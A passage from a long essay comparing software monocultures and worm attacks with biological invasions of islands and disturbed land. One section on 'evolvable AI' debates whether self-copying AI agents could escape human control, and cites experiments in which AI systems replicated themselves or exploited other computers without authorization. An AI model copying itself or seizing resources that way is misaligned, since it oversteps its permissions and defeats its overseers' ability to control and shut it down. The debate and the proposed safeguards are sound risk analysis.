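That decision shows what diversity costs Continental, but not whether uniformity is safe for everyone else. A company whose computers catch a worm infects other people's computers too, but pays for only part of the damage, which Geer's group called a market failure. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, accepts the economic case for uniformity for most organizations but makes an exception for systems that national defence depends on. He cites a study that found Microsoft had 85% of the United States government's market for office software,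 and argues that agencies should buy from more than one supplier even if it makes them less efficient. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it's much weaker than the 50% limit.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, told eWeek in 2006 that the danger had grown since then, but by 2010 he had changed his mind about much of the report. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still thought that monocultures were dangerous, but he believed that the original analysis had treated computers as if they were genetically identical potatoes. Two computers with the same operating system may have different patches, settings and antivirus programs, and sit behind different firewalls. He gave the example of the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Storm isn't a good test, though, because it spread mainly by email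 and usually needed someone to open an attachment. Many computers escaped because their owners didn't click.

Schneier also argued that two systems are "little better than one", because South American farmers are protected by growing hundreds of potato varieties. In the imaginary company with 1,000 computers, switching from one system to two cuts the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but creates an 18% chance of losing exactly half the computers. If the company can't operate with only half its computers, it is worse off than before. Whether Schneier is right therefore depends on how well each half can work without the other.

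### Diversity that costs almost nothing

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), by Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley, proposed having computers generate diversity automatically. Each copy of a program would do the same job for its user but differ internally in ways that matter to an attacker. Much of the argument about uniform software instead assumes that diversity means buying different products.

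Windows Vista used a version of this idea, address space layout randomization. Many worms got in through a buffer overflow, in which the attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The extra data spills into neighbouring memory and can make the program jump to an address the attacker has chosen. If every computer arranges its memory the same way, one address works on all of them. Vista placed important parts of memory at random positions. With 256 equally likely positions, for example, a worm that always used the same address would succeed on about 4 machines in 1,000 and usually crash the program on the rest.

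eWeek expected the feature to stop most of the buffer overflow tricks that about two-thirds of worm attacks relied on, and Geer called Microsoft's plans "real vindication". It is also a good answer to Aucsmith and Charney, because the administrators still look after one operating system and the custom programs still run. It does nothing, however, about flaws that don't depend on where things are in memory. An attacker with a stolen password can log in however the computer has arranged its memory, and the same mistake in a program's rules about who may read a file works on every copy.

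### Domesticated or feral

The main objection to *Evolvable AI* concerns AI's role as the invader. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI is "domesticated, not feral", as the title of his PNAS commentary puts it. He argues that people decide which systems to copy and which to discard, and they mostly choose obedient, helpful ones.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code and produce new versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues thought this example came closest to open evolution. Boudry points out that human-designed coding tests largely determine which versions reproduce, so the process is still breeding. Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls reproduction centrally once a company publishes a model for anyone to copy and modify. Boudry answers that nobody controlled dog breeding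 centrally either, and that it is still breeding when thousands of people with different tastes do it, even if some of them want a vicious dog.

This is a strong reply to the claim that AI already evolves in the wild, but a weaker one to the comparison with invasions, because a species can invade without evolving. The pigs that sailors left on islands came from farms, where people had controlled their breeding for thousands of years, and they ruined the vegetation without first evolving into a different kind of animal. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication often makes a species worse at surviving there but that some survive anyway. Boudry accepts that this could happen with AI. Another version of his essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, includes the abstract of his paper with Friederich,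 which concludes that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

He doesn't expect it to end in catastrophe, though. Virus writers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without either side winning, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. The only exception he mentions is early humans hunting large animals to extinction. Predators introduced to islands are a more relevant exception, since the birds they helped drive to extinction had not evolved alongside them. His rule works best where attackers and victims have had time to adapt to each other, and people who compare a network with an island doubt that this is true of networks.

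Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July that breeding can go wrong even when people control it. As AI becomes more complicated, developers will have to judge it by its behaviour, much as a farmer judges an animal, and they can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would happen about once a day in a system used a million times a day. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited flaws in other computers to do so without authorization. They argued that regulators should act on the worst case within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

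Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders also judged animals only by what they could see, and that too much precaution can kill people, as it did when opposition to nuclear power kept countries burning fossil fuels. The comparison with dogs overlooks that a badly bred dog can bite only those near it, while a million copies of a badly trained model all have the same fault, which makes the AI agents a monoculture too. The practical disagreement is smaller than the exchange suggests, because Boudry supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

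The self-copying experiments are the most important evidence in the reply, but they don't show whether the copies would survive. A copy needs a computer to run on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will control AI reproduction, at least at first, because they decide which systems get computing resources. An agent that stole those resources would escape that control until someone noticed and shut it down.

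Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it until someone can measure where a system falls. They list five things to assess: whether the system can copy itself or start new instances, whether changes to it persist, how variation arises, what makes some versions more successful than others, and what outside tools and services it can reach. Only the last has much to do with the place an agent might enter. They also want developers to keep lineage records showing how each version came from earlier ones. They propose six thresholds. Two are prohibitions, on acquiring cloud computing autonomously and on deploying itself unsupervised. The other four are required safeguards: agent versions that are signed and can be revoked, sandboxes, independent logs of risky actions, and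 shutdown tests. None of the six gives a number at which a system becomes dangerous.

### What would settle the argument

Both sides of the 2003 debate assumed attackers with a fixed list of tricks. Geer thought uniformity helps a worm because it leaves the worm with nothing to decide, and Schneier thought small differences between installations protect many of them. An adaptive attacker, which works out a separate approach for each target, weakens both arguments. It doesn't need identical computers, so diversity protects less than Geer hoped, and it can work around the differences in settings and firewalls that reassured Schneier. Uniformity would still save it effort, since it could reuse a method that had worked once. Experiments are needed to measure how much effort, and researchers tested a worm of this kind in 2026.

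Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether agents could last outside human control, and neither side has measured how quickly people would find and remove them. Uniform computers could make removal harder, because an agent that got into one could get into the rest. They could also make it easier, because a defender who learned to recognize the agent on one machine could search for it on all of them with the same program. Geer himself listed easier management, including automated management of risks, as the main advantage of having every computer alike.

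They also disagree about what turns a break-in into a disaster. Geer's group emphasized shared flaws, though they noted that other systems suffer when Windows machines become infected. If shared flaws matter most, the damage depends mainly on how many machines have the flaw, and mixing the software limits it. Gartenberg thought the connections between systems were the real weakness. If so, one broken machine can stop many others that the attacker never entered. Mixing operating systems would do little for a company whose departments all depend on one login server, because losing that server would stop their work whatever software they used.

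## Are islands easier to invade, or only easier to harm?

Comparing a sheltered computer network to a remote island is useful only if islands are vulnerable, and it matters whether they are easier to invade or only easier to harm. Elton thought they were too easy to invade. Botanists have since shown that islands have many alien species for their size, and invaders have wiped out many island animal species. Neither fact shows whether a rat or a seed that lands on an island is more likely to establish than one that lands on a mainland coast. The few direct tests of that question have found little difference.

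### Counting the aliens

At the average site in Lonsdale's survey, 16% of the plant species were alien, with a range from 1.3% in a South African reserve to 64% in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park. Islands had nearly three times the alien share of mainland sites. Because size and protection also affect the share, Lonsdale fitted a model that predicts the number of alien species from the number of native species, whether the site is an island, and whether it is a nature reserve. In that model, an island has about 2.6 times as many alien plant species as a mainland site with the same number of native species.

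Lonsdale then tested Elton's explanation, that islands have more alien species because they have fewer native ones. If Elton was right, the islands in the survey should have had fewer native species than mainland sites of the same area, but they didn't have noticeably fewer. This counts against his explanation, though perhaps less than it seems to, because his argument was mostly about remote oceanic islands. Lonsdale classed only four sites as oceanic islands belonging to no continent, and 11 of the others were islands off California.

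With far more data, a later team led by Wayne Dawson of Durham University compared the established alien species of 186 islands and 423 mainland regions in eight groups: mammals, birds, amphibians, reptiles, fish, spiders, ants and plants. Hawaii had the most, followed by New Zealand's North Island and the Lesser Sunda Islands of Indonesia, according to *Islands and coastal regions are threatened the most* (2017), a press release from iDiv, a German biodiversity centre that took part. Mainland coasts also had many. Isolation can't explain that, since they are joined to the rest of their continents, and Dawson suggested that ports might be the cause. Richer and more densely populated regions also had more alien species, and this effect was stronger on islands.

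Essl, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species*, counted the established alien plant species for every 100 native ones in 838 regions, 343 of them islands. The median was 48.1 on islands and 7.8 in mainland regions, about a sixfold difference. Alien plant species outnumber native ones on 82 of the islands, about a quarter. The only mainland region where they do is Iquique in Chile, which lies in the Atacama Desert and has few native plants.

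Essl and colleagues' sixfold figure is about twice Lonsdale's, partly because they calculated it differently. Lonsdale divided the number of alien species by the number of all species present, whereas Essl and colleagues divided it by the number of native species alone. By Lonsdale's method, the median island's flora is 32% alien and the median mainland region's is 7%, a ratio of about four and a half. With either method, having few native plants raises an island's score.

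But the raw counts of alien species on islands are high too. *Biological invasions*, a recent global assessment, gives 1,346 alien plants for Tahiti and 1,186 for Western Australia, which is more than two thousand times as large. The two figures come from different botanists, who may have used different rules for which plants count as established. Even a stricter list for Tahiti, though, would probably be very long for such a small island.

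### Why remote islands have the most

If islands are vulnerable because few species ever reached them, the most remote ones should be the most invaded. *Remoteness promotes biological invasions on islands worldwide* (Moser, Lenzner and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 257 tropical and subtropical islands. Biologists had long known that islands far from a continent have fewer native species because fewer ever arrived. The paper found that the number of alien species increased with remoteness for plants, ants, reptiles and mammals, but not for birds.

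These are counts of alien species, not ratios, so a small number of natives in the denominator can't produce the pattern. The pattern doesn't seem to come from one kind of habitat either. *Effects of land-use change and related pressures on alien and native subsets*, which covers 7,718 sites on 81 islands, also reports more aliens on more isolated islands across most types of land use.

Moser and colleagues argue that remote islands are easier to invade because their native species are fewer and more naive. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because distance should reduce the number of ships and therefore of stowaways. If remote islands have more alien species anyway, a larger share of the arrivals seems to survive there.

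But distance from a continent no longer means few arrivals. Franz Essl, who worked on all three of these global studies, told iDiv that Hawaii and New Zealand used to be very isolated but are now rich and trade intensively. The shortage of native species may itself have led people to bring in more aliens. Essl and colleagues suggest that people took so many plants to islands partly because they found few useful or ornamental ones there. *Invasive alien species on islands* (Russell, Meyer and colleagues, 2017) similarly lists forestry departments, botanical gardens and acclimatization societies (clubs that imported familiar animals and plants to the colonies) among those who tried to make up for what islands lacked. The shortage that Elton blamed could therefore produce high counts of alien species by increasing the number of arrivals, without making any one arrival more likely to survive.

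Bach, Kreft and colleagues (2022), in *Phylogenetic composition of native island floras influences naturalized alien species richness*, looked for evidence of vacant niches. They reasoned that island plants descended from a few successful colonists would be closely related, live in similar ways and leave many niches unused. They placed 42,135 native island plants on an evolutionary tree, measured the average evolutionary distance between the species on each of 249 islands, and compared it with that of random draws of the same number of species. Islands whose native plants were more closely related than expected by chance had more alien plant species.

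That is better evidence for Elton than a count of native species, because it bears on why having few native species might leave room for others. But the effect was smaller than that of remoteness, so it probably explains only part of the pattern. To account for differences in how many species reached each island, Bach and colleagues used the number of seaports and the brightness of the island's lights at night, a proxy for economic activity. Neither is a direct measure of the species that arrived. An island with one small port and a botanical garden that imported many plants could have received more plant species than one with three container terminals.

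Mongabay's *More remote islands might be more susceptible to invasive species* (2018) reports that Dietmar Moser advises remote islands to act strictly against new introductions. This is sensible whether islands are easier to invade or only easier to harm.

### What people brought ashore

Birds have the best introduction records, because people released most alien birds on purpose and often wrote it down. For 35 islands and archipelagoes, ecologists know how many alien bird species people introduced and how many became established. The number introduced explains 89% of the variation in the number established, while human population size alone explains 28%.

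Some of that 89% was bound to appear, since an island can't have more established species than people and nature brought to it. About half of these introductions failed. At that failure rate, the overlap between the number of species introduced and the number established would alone give a figure of around 50%, well below the 89% observed.

On these islands, human population and isolation appear to be the main influences on how many alien birds an island has if the analysis leaves out the number of species introduced. When that number is included, both effects shrink markedly, though neither disappears. The more isolated islands had received more species, with about 60% more introductions for each doubling of isolation at the same human population. The same could be true of the plants and ants in Moser and colleagues' data, where nobody knows the number of introductions. The bird result only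 raises that possibility, however, because birds were the one group in which Moser and colleagues saw no increase in alien species with remoteness.

The result for birds also holds outside islands. *The Global Distribution and Drivers of Alien Bird Species Richness* reports that the number of alien species established in a place is more closely associated with the number introduced there than with any other variable. The places with the most alien bird species include Hawaii and New Zealand, but also the United Kingdom, Japan and the Persian Gulf states.

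New Zealand has many alien birds even though most of the introductions failed. People released about 120 species there, and more than 80 died out, probably because so many birds died on the voyage that most species started with very few. In Lonsdale's terms, the number of species introduced (I) was about 120, and their survival rate (S) was less than a third.

Russell and colleagues say that ecologists now generally attribute the high counts on islands to arrivals, and that islands may be no more vulnerable to invasion than anywhere else. That seems right for birds. For plants and insects, the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Essl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worldwide figures for how many plant species people introduced, let alone how many seeds.

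Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, is a difficult case for both sides. *Eco-Defense against Invasions* counts 233 recorded landings there since the 1600s and at least 71 established alien insects, or about one for every three or four landings. The island has only 99 insect species in all. In the same article, the invasion biologist Dov Sax suggests that islands may have more alien species because people are drawn to them and have brought so many. Gough has had few visitors, yet most of its insect species are alien, which counts against his explanation. But the number of landings doesn't show how many insects arrived. A single crate of vegetables could have carried a dozen species, and nobody recorded how many died after reaching the island. There is also no mainland figure for comparison, because nobody has counted every vehicle and ship that has entered a country such as Portugal.

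### The same birds in two places

The fairest test compares how well the same species did on islands and on a mainland after people released them in both. Sol (2000), in *Are islands more susceptible to be invaded than continents?*, did this for 43 bird species introduced to both New Zealand and mainland Australia, and for 35 introduced to both Hawaii and the mainland United States.

| Outcome | New Zealand and Australia | Hawaii and mainland United States |
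|---|---|---|
| Established in both | 16 | 15 |
| Failed in both | 19 | 7 |
| Established only on the islands | 5 | 7 |
| Established only on the mainland | 3 | 6 |

Of the 43 bird species introduced to both New Zealand and Australia, 21 (49%) became established in New Zealand and 19 (44%) in Australia. Of the 35 introduced to both Hawaii and the mainland United States, 63% became established in Hawaii and 60% on the mainland. The success rate was slightly higher on the islands in both comparisons, but only species that succeeded in one place and failed in the other can show a difference. There were 21 such cases across the two comparisons, and in 12 of them the bird succeeded on the island. If islands made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about one time in three.

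In the first comparison, a bird's success depended much more on its species than on where people released it. With success rates of 49% and 44%, about 21 of the 43 species would have succeeded in one country and failed in the other if the two outcomes had been unrelated. Only eight did, and a species that failed in Australia usually failed in New Zealand too.

Sol also checked whether people had tried harder to introduce birds in one country. For the same species, the number of individuals released did not differ significantly between New Zealand and Australia. Few other studies of islands can show this. He concludes that if islands do resist invasion less than continents, the rule is "far from universal". It would be hard to claim more from 21 informative species. If introduced birds did much better on islands, the difference would probably have shown up, but a moderate difference could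 easily have gone unnoticed. Birds may also be a poor guide to rats or ants, because Hawaii and New Zealand were not short of native birds when Europeans arrived but had almost no native land mammals.

Plants allow a more controlled test because an experimenter can count the seeds. In 2001 and 2002, ecologists sowed three of the most common alien plants in the Mediterranean on six islands, from Mallorca in the west to Lesbos in the east. Each one-metre-square plot received 100 seeds of tree of heaven, 1,000 seeds of ice plant (a creeping succulent from South Africa) or 100 bulbs of Bermuda buttercup. After the first sowing, at least one seedling came up in 7% of the tree of heaven plots, 25% of the ice plant plots and 29% of the buttercup plots. After the second sowing, in a wetter year, the figures rose to 11%, 57% and 76%.

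Most of the seedlings died. By spring 2003, only three trees from the first sowing were alive, and in the next three years only the buttercup came up again. The ecologists concluded that these islands resist newcomers quite well, and that differences in how invaded they are may depend more on how many seeds arrive. They had sown some of the region's most successful invaders in fairly wet years, so a typical alien plant would presumably do worse.

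The experiment shows that a newcomer that reaches an island won't necessarily survive there. It had no mainland plots, so it can't show that islands are as hard to invade as the mainland. The researchers also pulled up the surviving seedlings on later visits to avoid starting an invasion, so nobody knows which would have founded a lasting population. And farmers and ships have been moving plants around the Mediterranean for thousands of years, so its islands are very different from the kind Elton had in mind.

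The food available to a newly arrived species may matter more than whether it lands on an island. *Island invasions by the non‐native vinegar fly Drosophila suzukii*, a recent two-year study, covers an alien fruit fly and the alien wasps that lay their eggs in it. The fly was everywhere on the islands studied, perhaps because an alien bramble that feeds it is so common there. The wasps were more likely to have established where the fly was more abundant. Since all of these places are islands, being an island can't explain why some were easier for the wasps to invade than others.

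### The records that would settle it

Sol's method is the right one, but it needs many more species. Suppose islands are moderately easier to invade, so that among bird species that establish on the island or the mainland but not both, 60% establish on the island. A researcher would need about 200 such species to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About a quarter of Sol's species fit that description, so the study would need roughly 700 species in total, each introduced both to an island and to a mainland with a similar climate.

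For every release, including those that failed, the records would have to give the date, the place, the number of individuals and whether the population survived. Agencies that release insects to control pests are the most promising source, because they breed and count the insects and check later whether they survived. Acclimatization societies kept some records of bird and fish releases. For accidental arrivals, the nearest equivalent is port inspectors' records of what they find in cargo, provided that they list the species and how many were alive, and that somebody checks years later whether the species established.

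The islands in the comparison should also range from near to remote. If their advantage doesn't grow with distance when the number of individuals released is equal, the pattern Moser and colleagues found probably results from what people carried to the islands.

### Small places with no refuge

The evidence on damage is much more one-sided. The 2023 IPBES assessment of invasive species attributes about 60% of recorded global extinctions at least partly to them, and 16% to them alone. About 90% of the extinctions it attributes mainly to invasive species happened on islands.

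Islands make up 3–5% of the world's land but have 15–20% of its land species, according to *Landscape, Human Disturbance, and Climate Factors Drive the Species Richness*. If islands have a fifth of the species and nine-tenths of the extinctions caused by invaders, invaders have been about 36 times as likely to drive an island species extinct as a mainland one. This estimate is crude because people notice the loss of a bird far more often than the loss of a beetle. The same paper cites an estimate that people are 12 times as likely to drive an island species extinct as a continental one, but that figure includes extinctions from hunting and forest clearance.

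Much of the damage comes from a few predators. A 2011 review by Félix Medina and colleagues estimated that cats on islands were responsible for at least 14% of the world's bird, mammal and reptile extinctions. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites this estimate slightly inaccurately, saying that feral cats are responsible for at least 14% of vertebrate extinctions on islands.

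Daniel Simberloff proposed in 1995 that islands appear so devastated mainly because they lack whole kinds of animals, not because they have few species overall. Many, for example, had no land mammals before people came. This explains why one newcomer can do enormous damage while dozens of others do hardly any. Russell and colleagues add that islands and their populations are small, so smaller losses can drive a species extinct.

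The brown tree snake reached Guam, an American territory in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in military cargo from the islands north of New Guinea. It climbs trees, hunts mostly at night and eats eggs, chicks and adult birds. Guam had no similar native predator, and its only native snake is a burrower about the size of an earthworm, so the forest birds had not needed to nest or roost out of a climbing snake's reach. By the late 1980s, most of Guam's native forest birds had disappeared from the wild there.

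Guam's birds were vulnerable because their island was small, as well as because they were naive. Guam is about 50 kilometres long, and within a few decades the snake had spread from one end to the other. On a continent, a bird that disappears from one valley may survive in the next and come back later, but Guam's birds had no such refuge on the island. The Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else and is extinct. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived because people caught some of the last ones and bred them in captivity. The Mariana fruit dove is gone from Guam but still lives on neighbouring islands that the snake hasn't colonized.

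The snakes also didn't starve as the birds ran out, because they could eat lizards and rodents, some of them introduced. So unlike the predators in Elton's simple models, they could keep hunting a species until none were left. Guam's forests offered few places to hide from an animal that climbs at night.

Guam provides strong evidence about harm but almost none about how easy islands are to enter, because nobody knows how many other snakes came ashore in cargo and died. Guam's birds were also an extreme case, and native animals don't always stay naive about introduced species. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* points out that the few studies of whether native animals recognize the smell of an introduced species took place hundreds or thousands of years after it arrived. By then, the surviving natives might have learned or evolved to avoid it.

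Invasive plants, by contrast, have caused very few extinctions of native plants on islands, if any, according to Russell and colleagues. In 2002 Sax and two colleagues found that plant arrivals on oceanic islands had far outnumbered extinctions, about doubling the number of plant species. Among land birds, gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but a steady total can hide a serious loss. If an island loses a flightless rail found nowhere else and gains the house sparrow, it has as many bird species as before, but the world has one fewer.

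Alien plants can do a lot of damage without causing extinctions, but it isn't clear whether each one does more damage on an island than on a mainland. *A global assessment of invasive plant impacts on resident species* combines many field studies and concludes that invasive plants are far more likely to significantly affect the number of resident plant and animal species on islands than on mainlands. But those islands weren't a random sample. They included Hawaii and New Zealand, which are among the most invaded places in the world, and researchers tend to study damage where they have already noticed some.

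Essl and colleagues instead measured the share of established alien plants that had become invasive, which their paper defines as threatening native biodiversity. The median share was 11.2% on islands and 9.2% in mainland regions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this measure, islands have more harmful plants because they have more alien plants, not because each one is more likely to become harmful. Both results can be true, because a list of invasive species records only whether somebody reported a threat. A plant can be listed in both Fiji and France while doing far more damage in Fiji.

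Isolation makes the damage worse, but it also makes an invasion easier to reverse. People have eliminated rats and mice from some smaller islands, and any new rats would have to come by boat, whereas on a continent they could walk in from the next farm. Russell and colleagues say eradication is possible early in an invasion, but later it has worked mostly for mammals. Native species still present have often recovered after an eradication. The snake has been established on Guam for more than seventy years, and nobody has yet removed it from the whole island.

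## Does disturbance open a place to invaders?

Disturbance can be brief compared with an island's isolation, which lasts for millions of years. A burnt hillside may be green again by the next summer. If disturbance makes land easier to invade, the effect should fade as the plants grow back, so the same field could be easy to invade in April and hard in August. Elton's examples included plenty of disturbed land, such as sprayed orchards and cleared forest in Malaya, but he mostly blamed its problems on having too few species. A later theory starts from the resources that a disturbance leaves unused.

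### What the residents leave over

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*, assume that a newly arrived plant needs light, water and nutrients, and that it does better when it doesn't have to compete hard for them. The rest of the theory follows from a subtraction:

unused resources = supply − uptake

Supply is what the sun, rain and soil provide, and uptake is what the resident plants capture. The more the plants leave unused, the easier the community is to invade. Supply can rise in a wet year, when fertilizer washes in from a farm, or when a fallen tree lets in light. Uptake can drop when fire, ploughing, grazing, insects or disease kills or weakens the residents. Disturbance is therefore only one way to open a community to invaders, since a wet year can also do it without killing any plants.

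Suppose that the soil of a meadow supplies 10 units of nitrogen a month and the resident plants take up all 10. A seedling that needs 5 units a month will starve there. Then somebody digs up most of the meadow. The surviving plants take up 2 units in the first month, and their uptake doubles every month as they grow. If a farmer instead fertilizes the undug meadow, raising the supply to 16 units, the residents take up 10 at first and 2 more each month. The amounts left unused are:

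| Month | Digging only | Fertilizer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seedling could start growing in the first two months after digging, in the first month after fertilizing, or in any of the first three months after both. By the fourth month the meadow has closed in every case, even though the fertilized soil is still richer than before, because the residents have grown enough to use the extra nitrogen. (The figures ignore whatever the newcomers take up, which would close the meadow sooner, and assume that rain washes away each month's leftovers.)

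Because the opening is short, it matters when seeds arrive. Seeds that blow in once a year on a random date have a one in six chance of landing during a two-month opening, but if seeds blow in every month, some are certain to land during it. Davis and colleagues expect invasions to come in bursts, when an opening coincides with a supply of seeds. They treat propagule pressure and the newcomer's traits as separate influences, so their theory is about the survival rate, which Lonsdale called S.

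They make seven predictions. Places where the supply of resources fluctuates should be easier to invade than places where it is steady. The risk should be highest just after the supply changes, and higher when the resident species are slow to use the extra resources. Disturbances and pest outbreaks that free resources should also raise the risk, as should introducing grazing animals, particularly on rich soil. Neither the number of species in a community nor its average productivity should have any general relationship with how easily newcomers get in, since a rich meadow and a poor one can both use up all the resources they get.

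The theory explains some results that otherwise look contradictory. In experiments, watering grassland made it easier for new plants to invade, and an artificial drought made it harder while the drought lasted. But a drought severe enough to kill the resident plants should make the land easier to invade once the rain returns. Someone comparing dry years with wet ones might therefore find that drought helps invaders, hinders them or makes no difference.

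The theory's main weakness is that ecologists can use it to explain almost any invasion afterwards, because a plant that has invaded must have found something left to use. It is only testable if somebody measures the supply and uptake beforehand, as Davis and some of his colleagues did with water in abandoned fields that trees were invading. They also admit that they don't know how well the theory applies to animals, which can drive rivals away from uneaten food.

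Later experiments have complicated the prediction about the number of species. *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader* describes a test of the shrub *Chromolaena odorata* in 315 artificial plant communities. Fluctuating nutrients had a weaker effect on the shrub's success in communities with more species, and the effect also depended on whether the resident plants came from the shrub's native range or from elsewhere. The number of species may matter little when resources are steady, but apparently it can affect how much of a sudden surplus a newcomer gets.

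### Disturbed land has more aliens, but not by much

Disturbed land usually has more alien plants than undisturbed land. *Non-native plant species benefit from disturbance* (Jauni, Gripenberg and Ramula, 2015) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Alien plants were more diverse and more abundant at disturbed sites than at undisturbed ones, while native plants were about equally diverse and abundant at both. Grazing and disturbance by people had the largest effects.

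The difference between aliens and natives is the most interesting part, because the light and nitrogen that disturbance frees should help any plant that can reach them. However, Jauni and colleagues warn that the kind of disturbance varied along with the habitat, the study's length and whether it was an experiment, so it's hard to say which mattered. They also limit their conclusion to alien plants already present in the community, so their result would include a weed that had already grown in a field for twenty years when a fire helped it spread.

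In 2008, Milan Chytrý and his co-authors compared 33 types of habitat in Catalonia, the Czech Republic and Great Britain, using plant lists from more than 50,000 plots. Alien species were common in frequently disturbed habitats with fluctuating nutrients, such as farmland and waste ground, and scarce in bogs, heaths and high mountain grassland. The three regions mostly had different alien species, but the same kinds of habitat were heavily invaded in all three.

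That consistency suggests that the habitat itself matters, as the fluctuating-resources theory would predict. But in all three regions, arable fields and waste ground also receive more seeds than mountain bogs. Vilà, Troumbis and Hulme (2008), who ran the sowing experiment on six Mediterranean islands, cite this similarity between habitats as one reason to test invasibility separately from propagule pressure, and for different species.

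Moles, Flores-Moreno and colleagues (2012), in *Invasions*, were much more skeptical about the importance of disturbance. They argued that ecologists had accepted it without proper tests, and used data from 200 sites around the world to compare the idea that disturbance itself encourages invasion with the idea that a change in the usual pattern of disturbance does. For a prairie that has burned and regrown every few years for thousands of years, another fire is part of the usual pattern. Putting out all the fires would be a change, even though it means less disturbance.

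The change did predict invasion better, explaining about twice as much of the variation between sites as disturbance did. But neither explained more than 7% of the variation in the introduced share of plant cover or species, so disturbance explained no more than about 3 or 4%.

This result is compatible with the meta-analysis. Suppose that half the sites have had a change in disturbance, the other half haven't, and the level of invasion follows a bell curve in each half. If the change explains 7% of the variation, a randomly chosen site with the change will be more invaded than one without it about 65% of the time. An effect of that size would show up reliably in a large collection of studies but would be almost useless for predicting how invaded a particular site is. Moles and colleagues also compared sites around the world, which differ in climate, soil and history, whereas a meta-analysis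 mostly combines comparisons between sites in the same study.

Davis and colleagues could reply that they would expect a weak correlation, because a site that burned ten years ago may have closed again long before anyone surveyed it. That is reasonable, but they could use the same reply to explain away almost any survey that failed to support the theory. They can explain part of the result about change more directly. Prairie plants adapted to fire regrow quickly and close the opening, while a forest that has never burned may take decades. It is less obvious why stopping fires would leave more resources unused.

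Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility*, found that the hypothesis explained how easily plants could get into a community, but not why alien plants benefited more than natives from disturbance. The aliens' advantage came mostly from annuals, plants that live for a single season, which made up a larger share of the local alien species than of the native ones.

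Suppose that a region has 100 alien plant species and 300 native ones, and that 60 species in each group are annuals. After a disturbance, every annual has a 20% chance of colonizing the bare ground and every longer-lived plant has a 5% chance, whether it is alien or native. On average, 14% of the aliens and 8% of the natives will succeed. The aliens' rate is nearly twice as high only because a larger share of them are annuals. Pearson and colleagues suggest that alien species may have evolved under different conditions, or that people may have introduced more of the kinds that do well on disturbed ground.

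### Bare ground or more seeds?

All these surveys have the same problem as Lonsdale's figures on park visitors, because people who disturb land also bring seeds to it. A road crew clears a strip of ground, and cars drop seeds along it for years. Suppose clearing raises a seed's chance of establishing from 1% to 10%, and cars bring ten times as many seeds to the roadside as reach the wood behind it. The roadside will then have a hundred times as many alien plants as the wood. A botanist who counts the plants can't tell whether this happened or whether clearing made no difference and a hundred times as many seeds arrived.

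A global study of islands, *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non‐native plants on islands*, supports the second explanation. Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024) used data on 4,308 alien plant species from 46 islands and archipelagos. They counted established species separately from those that had gone on to spread and do harm, which is what they mean by "invasion". Islands where people had modified more of the land had more established species but not more harmful ones. Temperature was linked only to the number of harmful species, which was higher on warmer islands. Large, mountainous islands, which have a greater variety of habitats, had more of both.

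Pfadenhauer and colleagues conclude that land use is probably a proxy for the number of introductions, which matters more for establishment than for what happens afterwards. That is plausible, but the result could also arise because farming supplies bare soil, even if no extra seeds arrive. A weed that can live only on ploughed ground would establish on a heavily farmed island and then stay in the fields without doing much harm.

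Pfadenhauer and colleagues also found no relationship between an island's isolation and its number of alien plants, whereas Moser and colleagues found more alien plants on remote tropical and subtropical islands. Pfadenhauer and colleagues think introductions by people have cancelled out the effect of isolation. They studied far fewer islands than Moser and colleagues did, so their result weakens the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it.

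Grasslands on continents show a similar pattern. For *Anthropogenic-based regional-scale factors most consistently explain plot-level exotic diversity in grasslands* (2014), MacDougall, Bennett and colleagues surveyed 32 natural grasslands in North America and Australia, using the same methods and one-metre-square plots at every site. They recorded 706 native species and 179 alien ones. Plots far from cultivated land or rivers had fewer alien species, as did plots at higher elevations or in wetter places. Plots in warmer climates had more. The researchers chose sites without regard to how many alien species grew there, except that they left out sites with none. This excluded their European, Asian and African grasslands, because most of those were uninvaded.

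Nearby cultivated land could supply seeds, or it could mean that people had also disturbed the grassland. MacDougall and colleagues say the cause can't be identified from a link between human activity and alien species alone.

Experiments can separate the effects of disturbance from those of seed supply by controlling the seeds. In 1990 researchers sowed a limestone grassland at Buxton, in the north of England, with 54 plant species that didn't already grow there. Each of the 18 plots contained a grid of patches, to which the researchers applied different amounts of fertilizer and disturbance every year. By 1995 the sown plants covered more ground in patches with more fertilizer and in those with more disturbance, and the combination had the strongest effect. Every patch had received the same mixture of seeds, so neither the number of seeds nor the choice of species can explain the difference.

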